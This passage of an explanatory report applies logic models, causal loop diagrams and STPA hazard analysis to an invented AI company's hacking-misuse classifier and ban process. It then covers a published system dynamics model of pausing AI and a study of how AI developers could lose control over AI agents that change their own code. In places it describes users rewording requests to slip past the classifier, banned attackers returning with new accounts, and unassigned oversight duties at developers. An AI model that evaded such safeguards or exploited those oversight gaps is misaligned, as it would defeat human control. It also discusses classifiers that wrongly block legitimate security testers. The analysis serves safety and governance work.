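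Clymer and colleagues also state their assumptions as checkable claims, for instance that red-team members are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. The model is probably weakest on attackers' persistence, because it relies on surveyed expert judgement and few people have watched real attackers give up. The outline of the argument covers harm through misuse but omits the security professionals whose requests the safeguards block, so a company that relied on it alone would leave the sixth row of the table blank.

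### Dark logic models

A dark logic model is a logic model of how a measure could cause harm. The idea comes from public health, and in particular from the Young People's Development Programme in England, which offered mentoring, arts and sport to teenagers aged 13 to 15 whom teachers and social workers considered at risk. One of its aims was to reduce teenage pregnancy. Evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar places without the programme, and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among the girls who took part. They did not randomise the study and lost touch with many participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful.

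The researchers had not worked out in advance how the programme might do harm, so they had no data to test their explanations. In one explanation, organisers met the government's recruitment targets by taking pupils whom schools sent in place of ordinary lessons, and these pupils may have come to feel that adults had labelled them as deviants.

In 2015 Bonell, who had led the evaluation, and colleagues proposed that evaluators write the harmful chain before a programme starts. They recommended three ways of finding one:

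- working out how people might respond to the rules, targets and resources around them;
- comparing the programme with similar ones that helped or harmed;
- asking people who know the local setting.

*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial that trains local volunteers as alcohol health champions, combined these with a checklist of five kinds of harm from Lorenc and Oliver.

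A programme can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, which researchers call a paradoxical effect. It can also cause a different harm, as in Stratil's (2024) example of wells in Bangladesh, which reduced deaths from dirty surface water but exposed an estimated 40 million people to arsenic.

A dark logic model of the hacking policy has to show how someone could end up worse off than with no policy at all. An attacker who gets past the classifier doesn't meet this test, because without the policy the attacker would have had the same help more easily. A penetration tester whose request the classifier blocks might meet it:

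1. The classifier blocks a tester who is checking whether a client's network has a known flaw.
2. The tester has no verified access and a deadline the next day, so leaves out the check.
3. The client never learns of the flaw and doesn't fix it.
4. A criminal finds it and breaks in.

This would be a paradoxical effect, since the policy would have caused a break-in. As in the ordinary model, each step has its own assumption. Step 2, for instance, assumes that the tester has no other suitable tool. If an open-weight model gives attackers the help they need, it may also help the tester. The availability of such a model is what most weakens the company's case for the policy, but it also weakens this objection to it. A later section examines the evidence on how often restrictions stop defenders.

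The five kinds of harm suggest other chains.

| Kind of harm | How the policy could cause it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Thieves steal the verified-access records and learn who guards which networks | Attempts to get into the applicant database |
| Psychological | Customers hear that the model is restricted and put off securing their own systems | Customers who cite the policy when they delay repairs |
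| Unequal effects | Freelancers and staff of small organisations can't prove an employer, so only large firms keep expert help | Approval rates by size of employer |
| Group and social | Students whom reviewers ban go to forums where criminals recruit | Interviews with students after a ban |
| Lost opportunity | Engineers work on the classifier when they could have been warning owners of vulnerable computers | Warnings sent per month |

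The company should choose the two or three harms that are both plausible and serious, since a long list of imaginary ones isn't useful. It should start collecting indicators for the chosen harms before launch, because it can't reconstruct the baseline afterwards.

The theory of change from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), lists 12 possible unintended consequences, including that children may tell adults less about harm online and may move to other platforms. Some early results are consistent with these two. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that the share of parents unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and that children reported more use of messaging services and online games. The regulator collected these data in March 2026 and dated its theory of change July 2026, so the document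 alone can't show that anyone predicted these results.

One of its 11 assumptions is that unintended consequences will not harm children's safety or wellbeing, which comes close to assuming that the policy succeeds. Other authors should avoid this, because an assumption is useful only if it identifies something specific that could turn out to be false.

### System-based logic models

The chains so far follow one policy from start to finish and mention its surroundings only where an assumption depends on them. *Logic models help make sense of complexity in systematic reviews* (Rohwer, Pfadenhauer and colleagues, 2017) offers templates for two kinds of model. The process-orientated template traces causal pathways from a measure to its outcomes, much as the table for the hacking restrictions does. The system-based template starts from the whole system that the measure becomes part of, and has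 places for the participants, the measure, how staff implement it, the context and the outcomes.

A system-based logic model of the hacking policy places the open-weight model under context and links it to both the attackers and the penetration testers. The chain shows it only once, as a threat to the fifth step, so a reader could easily miss that it also affects the defenders. The system-based model places budget cuts under implementation and links them to the review queue, appeals and the checks on applicants. The company could also draw the same classifier in two contexts, the chat application and the programming interface, to see which assumptions hold in only one.

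*Public health and social measures during health emergencies* (Rehfuess, Burns and colleagues, 2022) applied the system-based template to measures against COVID-19, in work for the World Health Organization. Governments had implemented these measures in very different ways and had no common terms for comparing them. The model was meant to give them a shared language and get them to consider unintended consequences. AI companies have a similar problem, since two firms can both announce a "cyber classifier" and mean quite different arrangements of software, staff and appeals.

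System-based models are broader, but *Social prescribing for people living with dementia (PLWD) and their carers*, the protocol for a review of how such patients are referred to community activities, describes them as "predominantly static" because they identify interactions without exploring them. Its researchers wanted to understand how the process worked, so they chose a process-orientated model. A company deciding where to set a blocking score probably needs a process-orientated model first. A system-based model is more useful when the company plans to move a measure into a new market or product.

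### Hidden feedback and false confidence

Critics of linear thinking in AI governance make a good case that a chain is not enough. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes policies as disturbances to a complex system and recommends asking how each one changes the system's behaviour. In the hacking example, if tired reviewers dismiss real attacks, the retrained classifier learns to let similar ones through, so fewer of them reach the queue. The table has no row for an output changing the activity that produced it, and every indicator in the first three rows could look good while this happened. A causal loop diagram, which the next section explains, can show this feedback.

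A chain can also seem more convincing than it should. If each of the 15 steps in Weiss's job-training example independently had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time, though a reader who checked the steps one by one would find each of them plausible. Funding requirements make this worse, because funders often require a logic model with a grant application and applicants have little reason to draw a weak one. *Logic Models on Health Information Technology–Related Interventions*, a review of 69 studies, attributes the method's frequent use in poorer settings partly to such requirements.

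Defenders of the method reply that the assumptions exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and that writing them down takes little effort. Weiss found that programme staff began to notice the "leaps of faith" in their own plans, and that some valued the exercise as much as the evaluation's results. The exercise can also reveal disagreements. In one of Weiss's illustrations, a preschool teacher believes in unconditional affection while her supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers, so their efforts may cancel out. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) makes a related argument about AI policy, that explicit causal models stop regulators from acting on visible signs of a problem while leaving its causes alone.

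The evidence for these benefits is thin and comes largely from supporters. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory based evaluation in practice*, examined six published evaluations built on programme theories. At least one had exposed a component that the programme didn't need, and others had raised new questions or found changes at intermediate steps. But the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory they were meant to test. Weiss had warned earlier that it was too soon to make grand promises.

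The reply answers the charge of false confidence, as long as the company marks which assumptions it has tested and which it has guessed. If most are untested, its managers should become less confident. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about feedback, because examining each step separately, however carefully, won't show that the last step changes the first.

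## Feedback loops and causal loop diagrams

A logic model leaves out feedback loops, such as the one in which reviewers' decisions retrain the classifier that fills their queue. A causal loop diagram shows these loops by joining variables with signed arrows. According to Cascade Institute's *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024), the loops distinguish it from many other diagrams of systems.

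### Signed arrows

Every item on the diagram must be able to rise or fall, so an analyst writes "strictness of filtering" rather than "the filter". A plus sign on an arrow means a rise in the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise be, and a fall makes it lower. A minus sign means the second variable moves the opposite way. *Systems Archetypes I* (Kim, 1992) uses "s" for same and "o" for opposite instead.

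*System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) defines an arrow's sign by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the company tightens its filter in a month when its customers double, and misuse rises. The arrow from strictness to misuse still has a minus sign if misuse would have risen more without the tightening.

Two loops in the hacking example pass through the strictness of filtering:

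- The correction loop: more misuse leads to stricter filtering (+), which reduces misuse (−).
- The departure loop: stricter filtering drives legitimate users to unrestricted models (+). Their fault reports, code and money improve those models (+), which raises misuse there (+). The resulting break-ins bring calls for stricter filtering (+), and the company tightens its filter again (+).

MacEwan University's *Systems Mapping* classifies a loop as reinforcing if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and as balancing if it has an odd number. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. The rule works because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, so a second one restores the original direction. The correction loop has one minus sign, so a rise in misuse leads to a fall in misuse, while the departure loop has none, so tightening leads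 to more tightening.

Some authors call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". Alberta CoLab's *Causal Loop Diagram* advises against this because "negative feedback" already has an everyday meaning. "Balancing" can also mislead because it sounds beneficial. If a new classifier cuts misuse, managers who see fewer incidents may give in to complaints and relax the blocking score, and some of the misuse returns. The correction loop protects the company against a sudden rise in misuse, but it also partly reverses improvements.

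The sign of some arrows depends on the circumstances or the size of the change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites research in which training on large amounts of AI-generated data made models worse in some circumstances, but notes that such data were central to DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems in steps. In the hacking example, a slightly stricter filter may prompt testers to apply for verified access, while a much stricter one may make them give up on the company. The analyst should label such an arrow with the range over which its sign holds.

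### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The review queue is a stock. Suppose 500 conversations enter it each day and reviewers clear 450. After 30 days, 1,500 are waiting, and a new arrival waits more than three days. If arrivals then fall to 460 a day, the queue still grows by 10 a day, although a manager who watches only arrivals sees an improvement.

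People find it hard to work out how an amount changes from its inflow and outflow. Sterman describes an exercise in which students at an elite business school saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the amount in the tub. The task needs only simple arithmetic, but their average score was 46%.

Stocks also explain why a loop can matter a great deal in one month and hardly at all in another. Sterman's main example is the spread of a new product by word of mouth, and the same equation works for a wording that gets past the classifier. Let N be the number of people on a forum and A the number who already know the wording. If each of them would tell k people a day on a forum where nobody else knew it, then

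new people per day = k × A × (N − A) / N.

People who learn the wording tell others, who tell still more people, so the spread is a reinforcing loop, but it is also limited by a balancing loop because each person who learns the wording leaves one fewer to tell. With N = 1,000 and k = 0.5, about 5 people learn it on a day when 10 already know, 125 when 500 know, and 45 when 900 know. The spread slows after the halfway point even if the company does nothing. An engineer who retrains the classifier around that time might wrongly conclude that the retraining caused the slowdown.

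A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Sterman reports that people commonly ignore delays, even ones they have been told about, and keep correcting a problem after they have already done enough. In the Beer Distribution Game, a supply-chain board game his field uses for teaching, each player has only one supplier and one customer, yet players produce wild swings in stock and average costs ten times higher than necessary.

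### Effects that do not come back

An unwelcome response to a measure may be only a side effect, a consequence outside the intended chain, rather than feedback. One example is the break-in at the blocked penetration tester's client in the dark logic model. The break-in becomes part of a feedback loop if, say, a newspaper blames AI for it, managers tighten the classifier, and the classifier blocks more testers.

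Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another service, as when a banned attacker switches to an open-weight model. Even if all of the activity moves, there may be no feedback. To include displacement in a loop, an analyst has to show how the attacker's activity elsewhere affects the company, for instance through the public calls in the departure loop.

A metric may also stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If managers reward reviewers for bans, reviewers may ban careless students, whose cases are quick to judge, and leave skilled attackers for later. Bans then go up while misuse stays the same. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues, without data, that companies respond to regulation in a similar way, by designing systems to fit the legal categories rather than to be safer. In a causal loop diagram, this problem is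 a fault in the arrow between the metric and the goal, and it does not form a loop by itself.

The misleading number becomes part of a feedback loop when someone acts on it. Sterman summarises research by Rogelio Oliva on service work, including a study of a large commercial bank. At busy times, staff spent less time with each customer. Managers often mistake such shortcuts for productivity gains and use them to justify cutting resources, which makes the next busy period worse. At the bank, quality and revenue fell steadily. A manager at the invented company could make the same error by treating faster reviews as better ones.

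### Loop gain

Signs show the direction of a loop's effect but not its size. Loop gain, g, is the size of the change that returns around a loop for each unit of initial change.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new classifier directly prevents 100 incidents a month. Call this direct effect D. Managers who see fewer incidents relax the blocking score, and for every incident prevented they let 0.6 of an incident back in. The settled effect E is then the direct effect minus what comes back:

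E = D − gE, so E = D/(1 + g).

With D = 100 and g = 0.6, the settled effect is 100/1.6, or 62.5 incidents a month, so the company keeps a little under two thirds of the improvement.

Managers work from last month's figures, though, so each month's effect is D minus g times the previous month's effect. In the first month the classifier prevents all 100. Managers then let 60 back in, which leaves 40 prevented in the second month. Because only 40 were prevented, they next let 24 back in, which leaves 76 in the third month. The table continues this sequence and compares it with the sequences for other gains.

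| Month | Balancing, g = 0.6 | Balancing, g = 1 | Balancing, g = 1.2 | Reinforcing, g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | −20 | 160 |
| 3 | 76 | 100 | 124 | 196 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 0 | −48.8 | 217.6 |
| 5 | 67.4 | 100 | 158.6 | 230.6 |
| Settles at | 62.5 | Never | Never | 250 |

With g = 0.6, the effect crosses 62.5 each month and ends up 60% as far from it as the month before. With g = 1 the distance stays the same, and with g above 1 it grows. The formula still gives 45.5 for g = 1.2, but the effect never settles there. Real swings would eventually stop growing, if only because managers can't relax a filter further than switching it off.

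The swings never end because the gain is high and managers react fully to figures that are a month old. Suppose managers with the same gain of 1.2 move only halfway each month towards the setting implied by last month's figures. The effect then runs 100, 40, 46, 45.4 and settles close to 45.5. A company whose filter alternates between too strict and too loose may therefore need managers who adjust it more gradually, and a better classifier may not help.

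D/(1 + g) is above zero however large g is, so a balancing loop of this kind, once settled, can shrink a measure's effect almost to nothing but can't reverse it. If the company finds more misuse after the loop has settled than before it acted, another causal path, such as a side effect, must be responsible. Before the loop settles, the direction of the change can be misleading. With a gain of 1.2, an evaluator who looked only at the second month would conclude that the new classifier had caused 20 incidents.

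For a reinforcing loop, the returning change adds to the direct effect:

E = D + gE, so E = D/(1 − g), as long as g is below 1.

In a reinforcing loop, a gain of 0.6 turns an initial effect of 100 into 250. At a gain of 1 or above, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Errors in estimating the gain also matter more in reinforcing loops than in balancing ones. Raising the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the settled effect from 500 to 1,000 in a reinforcing loop, but only from 55.6 to 52.6 in a balancing loop.

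The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows, which makes long loops weaker than they look in a diagram. The departure loop has five arrows. If each passes on 80% of the percentage change it receives, the gain is about 0.33, and an initial 10% tightening of the filter ends up as almost 15%. If each passes on half, the gain is about 0.03 and the 10% becomes 10.3%, an increase too small to notice. The arrow from departing users to better unrestricted models is probably the weakest of the five, since a firm that releases an open-weight model for its own commercial reasons may gain little from a few thousand security testers. A later section examines the evidence on whether legitimate users leave in the first place.

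Displacement is calculated differently from a balancing loop. If 60 of the 100 incidents move to another model, the company's measure prevents 40, and that number stays constant. With a balancing loop of gain 0.6, the measure eventually prevents 62.5, because the counteraction shrinks as the effect shrinks. An analyst who reads "60% comes back" in a report needs to know which of these it describes.

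### Policy resistance

Sterman uses the term "policy resistance" for cases in which a system's response to an intervention defeats the intervention. This often happens because other people have their own goals and act to restore what the policy has disturbed. In one of his examples, smokers of low-nicotine cigarettes still want a certain dose of nicotine, so they smoke more cigarettes, take longer drags and hold the smoke in longer. By Sterman's account, they end up taking in more carcinogens and carbon monoxide than before.

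This is consistent with the algebra even though a balancing loop has made things worse, because the loop restores the dose of nicotine and the extra carcinogens are a side effect. An analyst who wants to predict resistance to the hacking restrictions should therefore ask what each person is trying to hold steady, starting with the aims in the company's inventory of actors.

Sterman's examples of policy resistance are uneven. One is that the United States spent more on health care than any other country and still left over 40 million people uninsured. That result is disappointing, but the example includes neither a specific policy nor a response that defeated it. People who like the idea of policy resistance can easily start to see it in every failure.

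The more common mistake is to miss loops altogether. Sterman cites studies that found virtually no feedback loops in political leaders' reasoning about cause and effect. Experience doesn't reliably correct this. In *Learning from Evidence in a Complex World*, Sterman (2006) argues that people may fail to learn even from strong evidence, because their existing beliefs lead them to false conclusions that then seem to confirm themselves.

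#### Fixes that fail

Researchers in Sterman's field have collected recurring arrangements of loops, which they call archetypes. In the archetype Kim calls "fixes that fail", a quick solution relieves a symptom, but its unintended consequences later bring the symptom back, as bad as before or worse.

Suppose that after a break-in makes the news, the company's engineers block every request that names one of 50 hacking tools. Misuse falls that week, as the engineers intended, through a balancing loop. Over the next few months, people on forums invent code words for the tools. The engineers now have fewer plainly worded examples to train the classifier on, so more misuse gets through and they block more names, which makes this slower loop reinforcing. Kim advises admitting that the fix only relieves a symptom and committing to solve the underlying problem as well.

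#### Shifting the burden

In "shifting the burden", a solution to the symptom draws attention away from a more fundamental one. Many break-ins succeed because the owner of a computer has not fixed a known flaw. The company could use its model to find such flaws and warn the owners, but this is slow, while a stricter classifier reduces incidents by the end of the quarter. As incidents fall, managers see less reason to pay for warnings. The staff who knew how to contact owners move to other jobs, and the company becomes more dependent on its classifier.

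Kim adds that whether a solution counts as symptomatic or fundamental often depends on perspective. A computer owner may see the unfixed flaw as the fundamental problem. The company may fairly reply that it controls its own model but not other people's computers. It can still send warnings, though.

Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, lists ten of these patterns and warns that managers will struggle to find where a change would help unless they know the variables in their own case. The "shifting the burden" pattern, for example, is a reason to check whether the warnings budget fell after the classifier improved. If it didn't, the pattern doesn't apply.

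### A published model of pausing AI

Most published causal diagrams of AI policy are much larger than the hacking example and have much less data behind them. One of the more detailed is *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a project by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues for the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. It simulates how AI development, public harm and regulation affect one another, and users can change its settings to match their own beliefs.

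The model has three layers. One covers the technology and its market, another covers present and future harms, and the third covers the political response, which acts back on the technology. The main loops are:

- More capable AI helps people to build still more capable AI (reinforcing).
- More capable AI causes harm and raises the risk of losing control of it. This increases public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability (balancing).
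- AI development makes the economy depend on AI, which funds lobbying against a pause, and development continues (reinforcing).

Safety research also benefits from better AI, but it competes with the capabilities it is meant to control. Activists speed up regulation after harm occurs, while industry slows it down.

WillPetillo and colleagues began with short written stories about how AI affects society. Some searched the literature for evidence for and against the stories, while others turned the stories into diagrams. They kept a variable only if it helped complete a loop in a story that research supported. This is more care than most such diagrams receive, but evidence for a story as a whole may not cover every arrow in it, and the support for individual arrows varies a good deal.

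| Arrow | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More capable AI speeds up the next advance | Partial. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. This fits the loop, but investors who spent more for other reasons would produce the same growth. |
| More capable AI helps safety research | Partial. Researchers already use AI models to evaluate other models. Kolt and colleagues see this as a possible source of new and dangerous loops. |
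| Public grievance leads to regulation | Weak. Governments have passed AI rules, but that doesn't show what moved them to. President Trump revoked the main US executive order on AI safety in January 2025, while the technology was still advancing. |
| Regulation limits capability | None in the post, which discusses a proposed transparency law but names no law that has slowed AI development. |
| Developers can't easily reverse an open release | Strong. Nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded. |

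The balancing loop, which a pause would depend on, therefore has the weakest support. Readers may still find it plausible, and a lack of past cases is expected with a new technology, but the simulation can't supply the missing evidence.

Its most precise result has the same limitation. WillPetillo and colleagues made a small version of the model in which a limit rises toward a growing capacity. They found that the outcome depends on how fast the gap between the two turns into new limits, compared with how fast capacity grows. In a simple pair of equations that reproduces this, capacity grows each period by a times the gap and the limit rises by k times the gap, so the gap changes by (a − k) times itself. If the gap starts at 10, with a = 0.2 and k = 0.3, capacity grows by 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, and levels off after adding 20 in total. With k = 0.2, it grows by 2 every period forever. With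 k = 0.15, the gap widens by 5% a period and growth accelerates.

This result is useful because it shows that regulation can respond steadily and still be too slow to catch up. But it follows from the equations alone, and nobody knows k for any real government. The full model puts most things on a scale from 0 to 1, and it isn't clear what one would measure to find k on that scale.

WillPetillo and colleagues call the output of such a large and speculative model "somewhat arbitrary", and they have not yet tested how far the results depend on the exact settings. They see clearer thinking as the main benefit, and report that having to choose numbers exposed assumptions they had not noticed. That is believable, but it helps the people who build a model more than those who read its graphs. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) presents regular outside audits as a balancing loop that corrects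 bias in AI systems, but does not measure whether they do. An audit closes that loop only if somebody who can change the system reads the findings and acts on them.

### The objection that a diagram can explain anything

Critics can fairly say that a diagram with both kinds of loop fits every possible result. If misuse falls after the company tightens its filter, an analyst can say the correction loop was stronger. If the company keeps tightening and misuse rises elsewhere, the analyst can say the departure loop was stronger, and if nothing changes, that the loops cancelled out. The analyst can also add arrows to explain any result that is still surprising.

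This is true of a diagram with only signs on it. Sterman accepts that people can work out the behaviour of a single loop by intuition but generally not of several interacting loops, and he recommends computer simulation. Homer and Hirsch (2006), in *System Dynamics Modeling for Public Health*, likewise favour simulation models because researchers can test them systematically. Simulation doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any history. The model of pausing AI has a further problem, because its makers treat their own sense of a plausible outcome as a constraint and reconsider the logic whenever the model produces an implausible one. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means the model's agreement with their expectations isn't evidence for it.

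A better answer is to write down the expected sizes and delays of the effects before looking at the results. Suppose the company's new classifier prevents 100 incidents in its first month and 40 in its second. One analyst thinks that attackers took a month to find another model, and that 60 of the 100 incidents then moved there permanently. Another thinks that managers relaxed the filter, creating a feedback loop with a gain of 0.6. Both explanations fit the figures so far. For the third month, displacement predicts 40 again and the loop predicts 76, so one more month of data should favour one of them, unless monthly variation in incidents hides the difference. A later section covers other ways to test whether a loop exists.

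Individual arrows can also be wrong. If departing security professionals improve unrestricted models, those models should improve faster at the tasks the company restricts than at similar tasks it allows. If they improve equally fast at both, the arrow is weak, and so is the departure loop. As Sterman notes, people tend to stop looking for causes once they have found one that seems sufficient. A loop can easily seem sufficient, so this kind of check is worth doing early.

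Egan and McGill, writing about public health, describe research by Haynes and colleagues in which some participants found system maps confusing and answered claims that the world is complex with "We already know that!" Some also doubted that systems thinking could inform specific decisions. A company can avoid much of this by drawing only the loops relevant to its decision. To choose a blocking score, it may need only the correction loop and the departure loop.

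Another criticism is that a model influences which evidence people take seriously. *System dynamics modelling and the use of evidence to inform policymaking* argues that modelling a policy problem also identifies which data count as relevant. In the hacking example, monthly incident counts fit easily into a simulation, but an interview with a clinic whose records were stolen doesn't, so the discussion may leave out the clinic. The analyst can include such evidence by recording it beside the arrow it concerns, even if it is never quantified.

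Alberta CoLab points out that causal loop diagrams don't show how a system adapts and evolves. More data won't remove this limitation, because the arrows stay where the analyst drew them. If attackers stop rewording requests and start buying verified accounts from dishonest employees of security firms, the old diagram has no arrow for the new tactic, and a simulation based on that diagram will keep calculating how quickly forum users find new wordings.

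## Control structures and hazard analysis

A control structure is a diagram of who can act on what, and what information they get back. For example, it shows who tightens a filter in response to misuse and how that person finds out about the misuse. A causal loop diagram can omit both and have only an arrow from misuse to stricter filtering. Analysts examine control structures for hazards with STPA, a method that Leveson based on a theory of how accidents happen.

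### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, and tried to prevent the next one by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between the failures. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposed a broader explanation called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over how a system behaves, and broken parts are only one cause of inadequate control.

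The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a stoppage of Washington State's ferry service that occurred even though neither the ferries nor the devices involved had broken. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When drivers parked on the ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, which disabled the cars. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

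STAMP describes control as a loop with five main elements:

- The controller is the person, organisation or program that makes the decisions, such as a reviewer at the invented company.
- A control action is a command the controller can give, such as a ban.
- The controlled process is whatever the command is meant to change, here a user's access to the model.
- Feedback is information about the controlled process that returns to the controller, such as the conversations in the review queue.
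- The process model is what the controller believes about the controlled process, for instance that this user is an attacker.

Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The software on the Mars Polar Lander was meant to shut down the engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen but had left it out of the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground.

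The same loop describes managers and regulators. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies it to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where every physical safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming its catalyst pellets with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that the two would not react. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, even though the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. As the pressure rose, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. They had no training in start-up and no display of how fast the temperature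 was rising. Government inspectors had mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

### STPA on the account ban

#### Losses and hazards

STPA starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is damage to something people value, and a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only some of the causes of a loss. Engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind. Likewise, the company can limit who gets the model's help to attack a clinic's network, but it can't make the clinic fix the network.

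For the ban, one loss is a break-in to someone's computer, and another is that a security professional can't do legitimate work. Two hazards matter most:

- **H1:** someone preparing a break-in can use the model to help with it.
- **H2:** someone testing a network with its owner's permission can't use the model.

H2 can lead to both losses, as in the dark logic model of the blocked tester. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. The constraint for H2 is that people with an owner's permission must be able to use the model for their tests.

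#### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure. Analysts usually put the controllers with the most authority at the top, with commands running down and feedback running up. The part around the ban has four loops, which can also be listed in a table.

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set budgets and targets | The review team | Monthly counts of bans and appeals | Few appeals mean few mistakes |
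| Reviewers | Dismiss, warn, ban | A user's access through one account | Conversations in the queue | This user is, or isn't, an attacker |
| Account software | Refuse a registration | New accounts | Email address and payment card | A new card means a new person |
| Engineers | Retrain the classifier | Which conversations reach the queue | Reviewers' decisions | A ban marks a real attack |

An order shown in a control structure may not be obeyed. The reviewer's row shows only that a reviewer can close an account, and the user may well open another. Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a fault, such as a controller who lacks the information to choose orders well. In this table, as in the inventory of actors, nobody at the company learns what a user does after a ban.

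#### Unsafe control actions

Whether a command is safe depends on its context, so the third step is to find the contexts in which a ban, or the lack of one, creates a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds of unsafe control action. Where one kind covers several mistakes, the table lists them separately.

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Reviewers don't ban a user whose conversations show a break-in under way | H1 |
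| Given when harmful | Reviewers ban a penetration tester who has the client's permission | H2 |
| Given too early | Reviewers ban a user after one ambiguous message, when the next would have shown the owner's permission | H2 |
| Given too late | Reviewers ban an attacker after the model has written working attack code | H1 |
| Given in the wrong order | Reviewers close one of a reseller's accounts before engineers have identified the others, and the attacker moves to one of those | H1 |
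| Stopped too soon | Staff lift an attacker's ban without rereading the conversations | H1 |
| Applied too long | A ban stays in force after the tester has proved the client's permission | H2 |

A company that tracked only missed attackers would look for four of these seven mistakes.

#### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct action could fail to have its effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for this step because new practitioners may get stuck on it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set the procedure out as four questions about where in the loop things go wrong. Applied to the ban, they lead to scenarios like these:

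1. The reviewer has the right information but decides badly, for example by sparing a large customer.
2. The reviewer decides badly because information is wrong, late or missing.
3. The reviewer decides correctly but the ban doesn't take full effect. The account closes in the chat application, for instance, while an access key for the programming interface keeps working.
4. The ban takes effect but the attacker returns with a second payment card.

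The case of the tester whom reviewers ban by mistake belongs under the second question. The company accepts appeals, but suppose that users must log in to open the appeal form. Users who have only received a warning can still appeal, but a ban closes the account, so the tester has no way to report the mistake.

The reviewer hears nothing and still believes the ban was right. When the engineers retrain the classifier, they use the banned tester's work as an example of an attack. The classifier then gives similar work a higher score, which puts more testers in the review queue. The managers see few appeals and are reassured. If reviewers ban 200 people a month and 40 of the bans are mistaken, perhaps two testers will get an appeal through from a colleague's account. Managers who use appeals to count mistakes would estimate an error rate of 1%, when the actual rate is 20%.

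Leveson and Thomas describe a simpler case of missing feedback at the University of Graz in Austria, where pilots kept breaking a flight simulator's brake pedals, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best solution was to add the movement to the software.

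Retraining the reviewers would not fix the problem. The company needs an appeal form that works without an account, someone other than the original reviewer to read the appeals, and a way for corrected decisions to reach the engineers before they next retrain the classifier. If the corrections don't reach the engineers, testers will get their accounts back but the classifier will keep learning from the mistakes. Attackers will appeal too, so the company has to ask for evidence, such as a letter from the client that staff can check with the client.

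Researchers who measure AI systems also collect relatively little feedback about users. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, treat a measurement as the feedback in a control loop. They examined 791 measures of ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy, from 257 papers. Some measures counted in more than one category: 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% assessed its output, and 25.4% assessed how users interact with the output. Their main search ended in August 2023 and did not focus on misuse, so the proportions may differ for today's security measures.

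### Gaps in what AI developers publish

Carlucci and colleagues used three such methods to study how staff at a developer of advanced AI might lose the ability to halt or reverse the changes that AI agents make to the company's own code and systems. Because no company publishes a full account of who controls what, they modelled a generic developer using the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and Californian and European law.

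Their first method was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which analysts normally use to review a system's plan before it is built. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. The analysis of the generic developer produced a control model with 21 rows and revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Three patterns among these concern governance.

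Four control actions have no named executor: maintaining the policy on what the model may access; assessing catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models and summarising them every quarter; pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls; and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Californian law requires those reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but an outsider can't tell from the public documents who at the company has to make them.

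The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce limits on what an AI agent may access and do, but not who writes or revises those limits. Staff may check each change to the company's code while no one is responsible for how permissive the limits have become overall.

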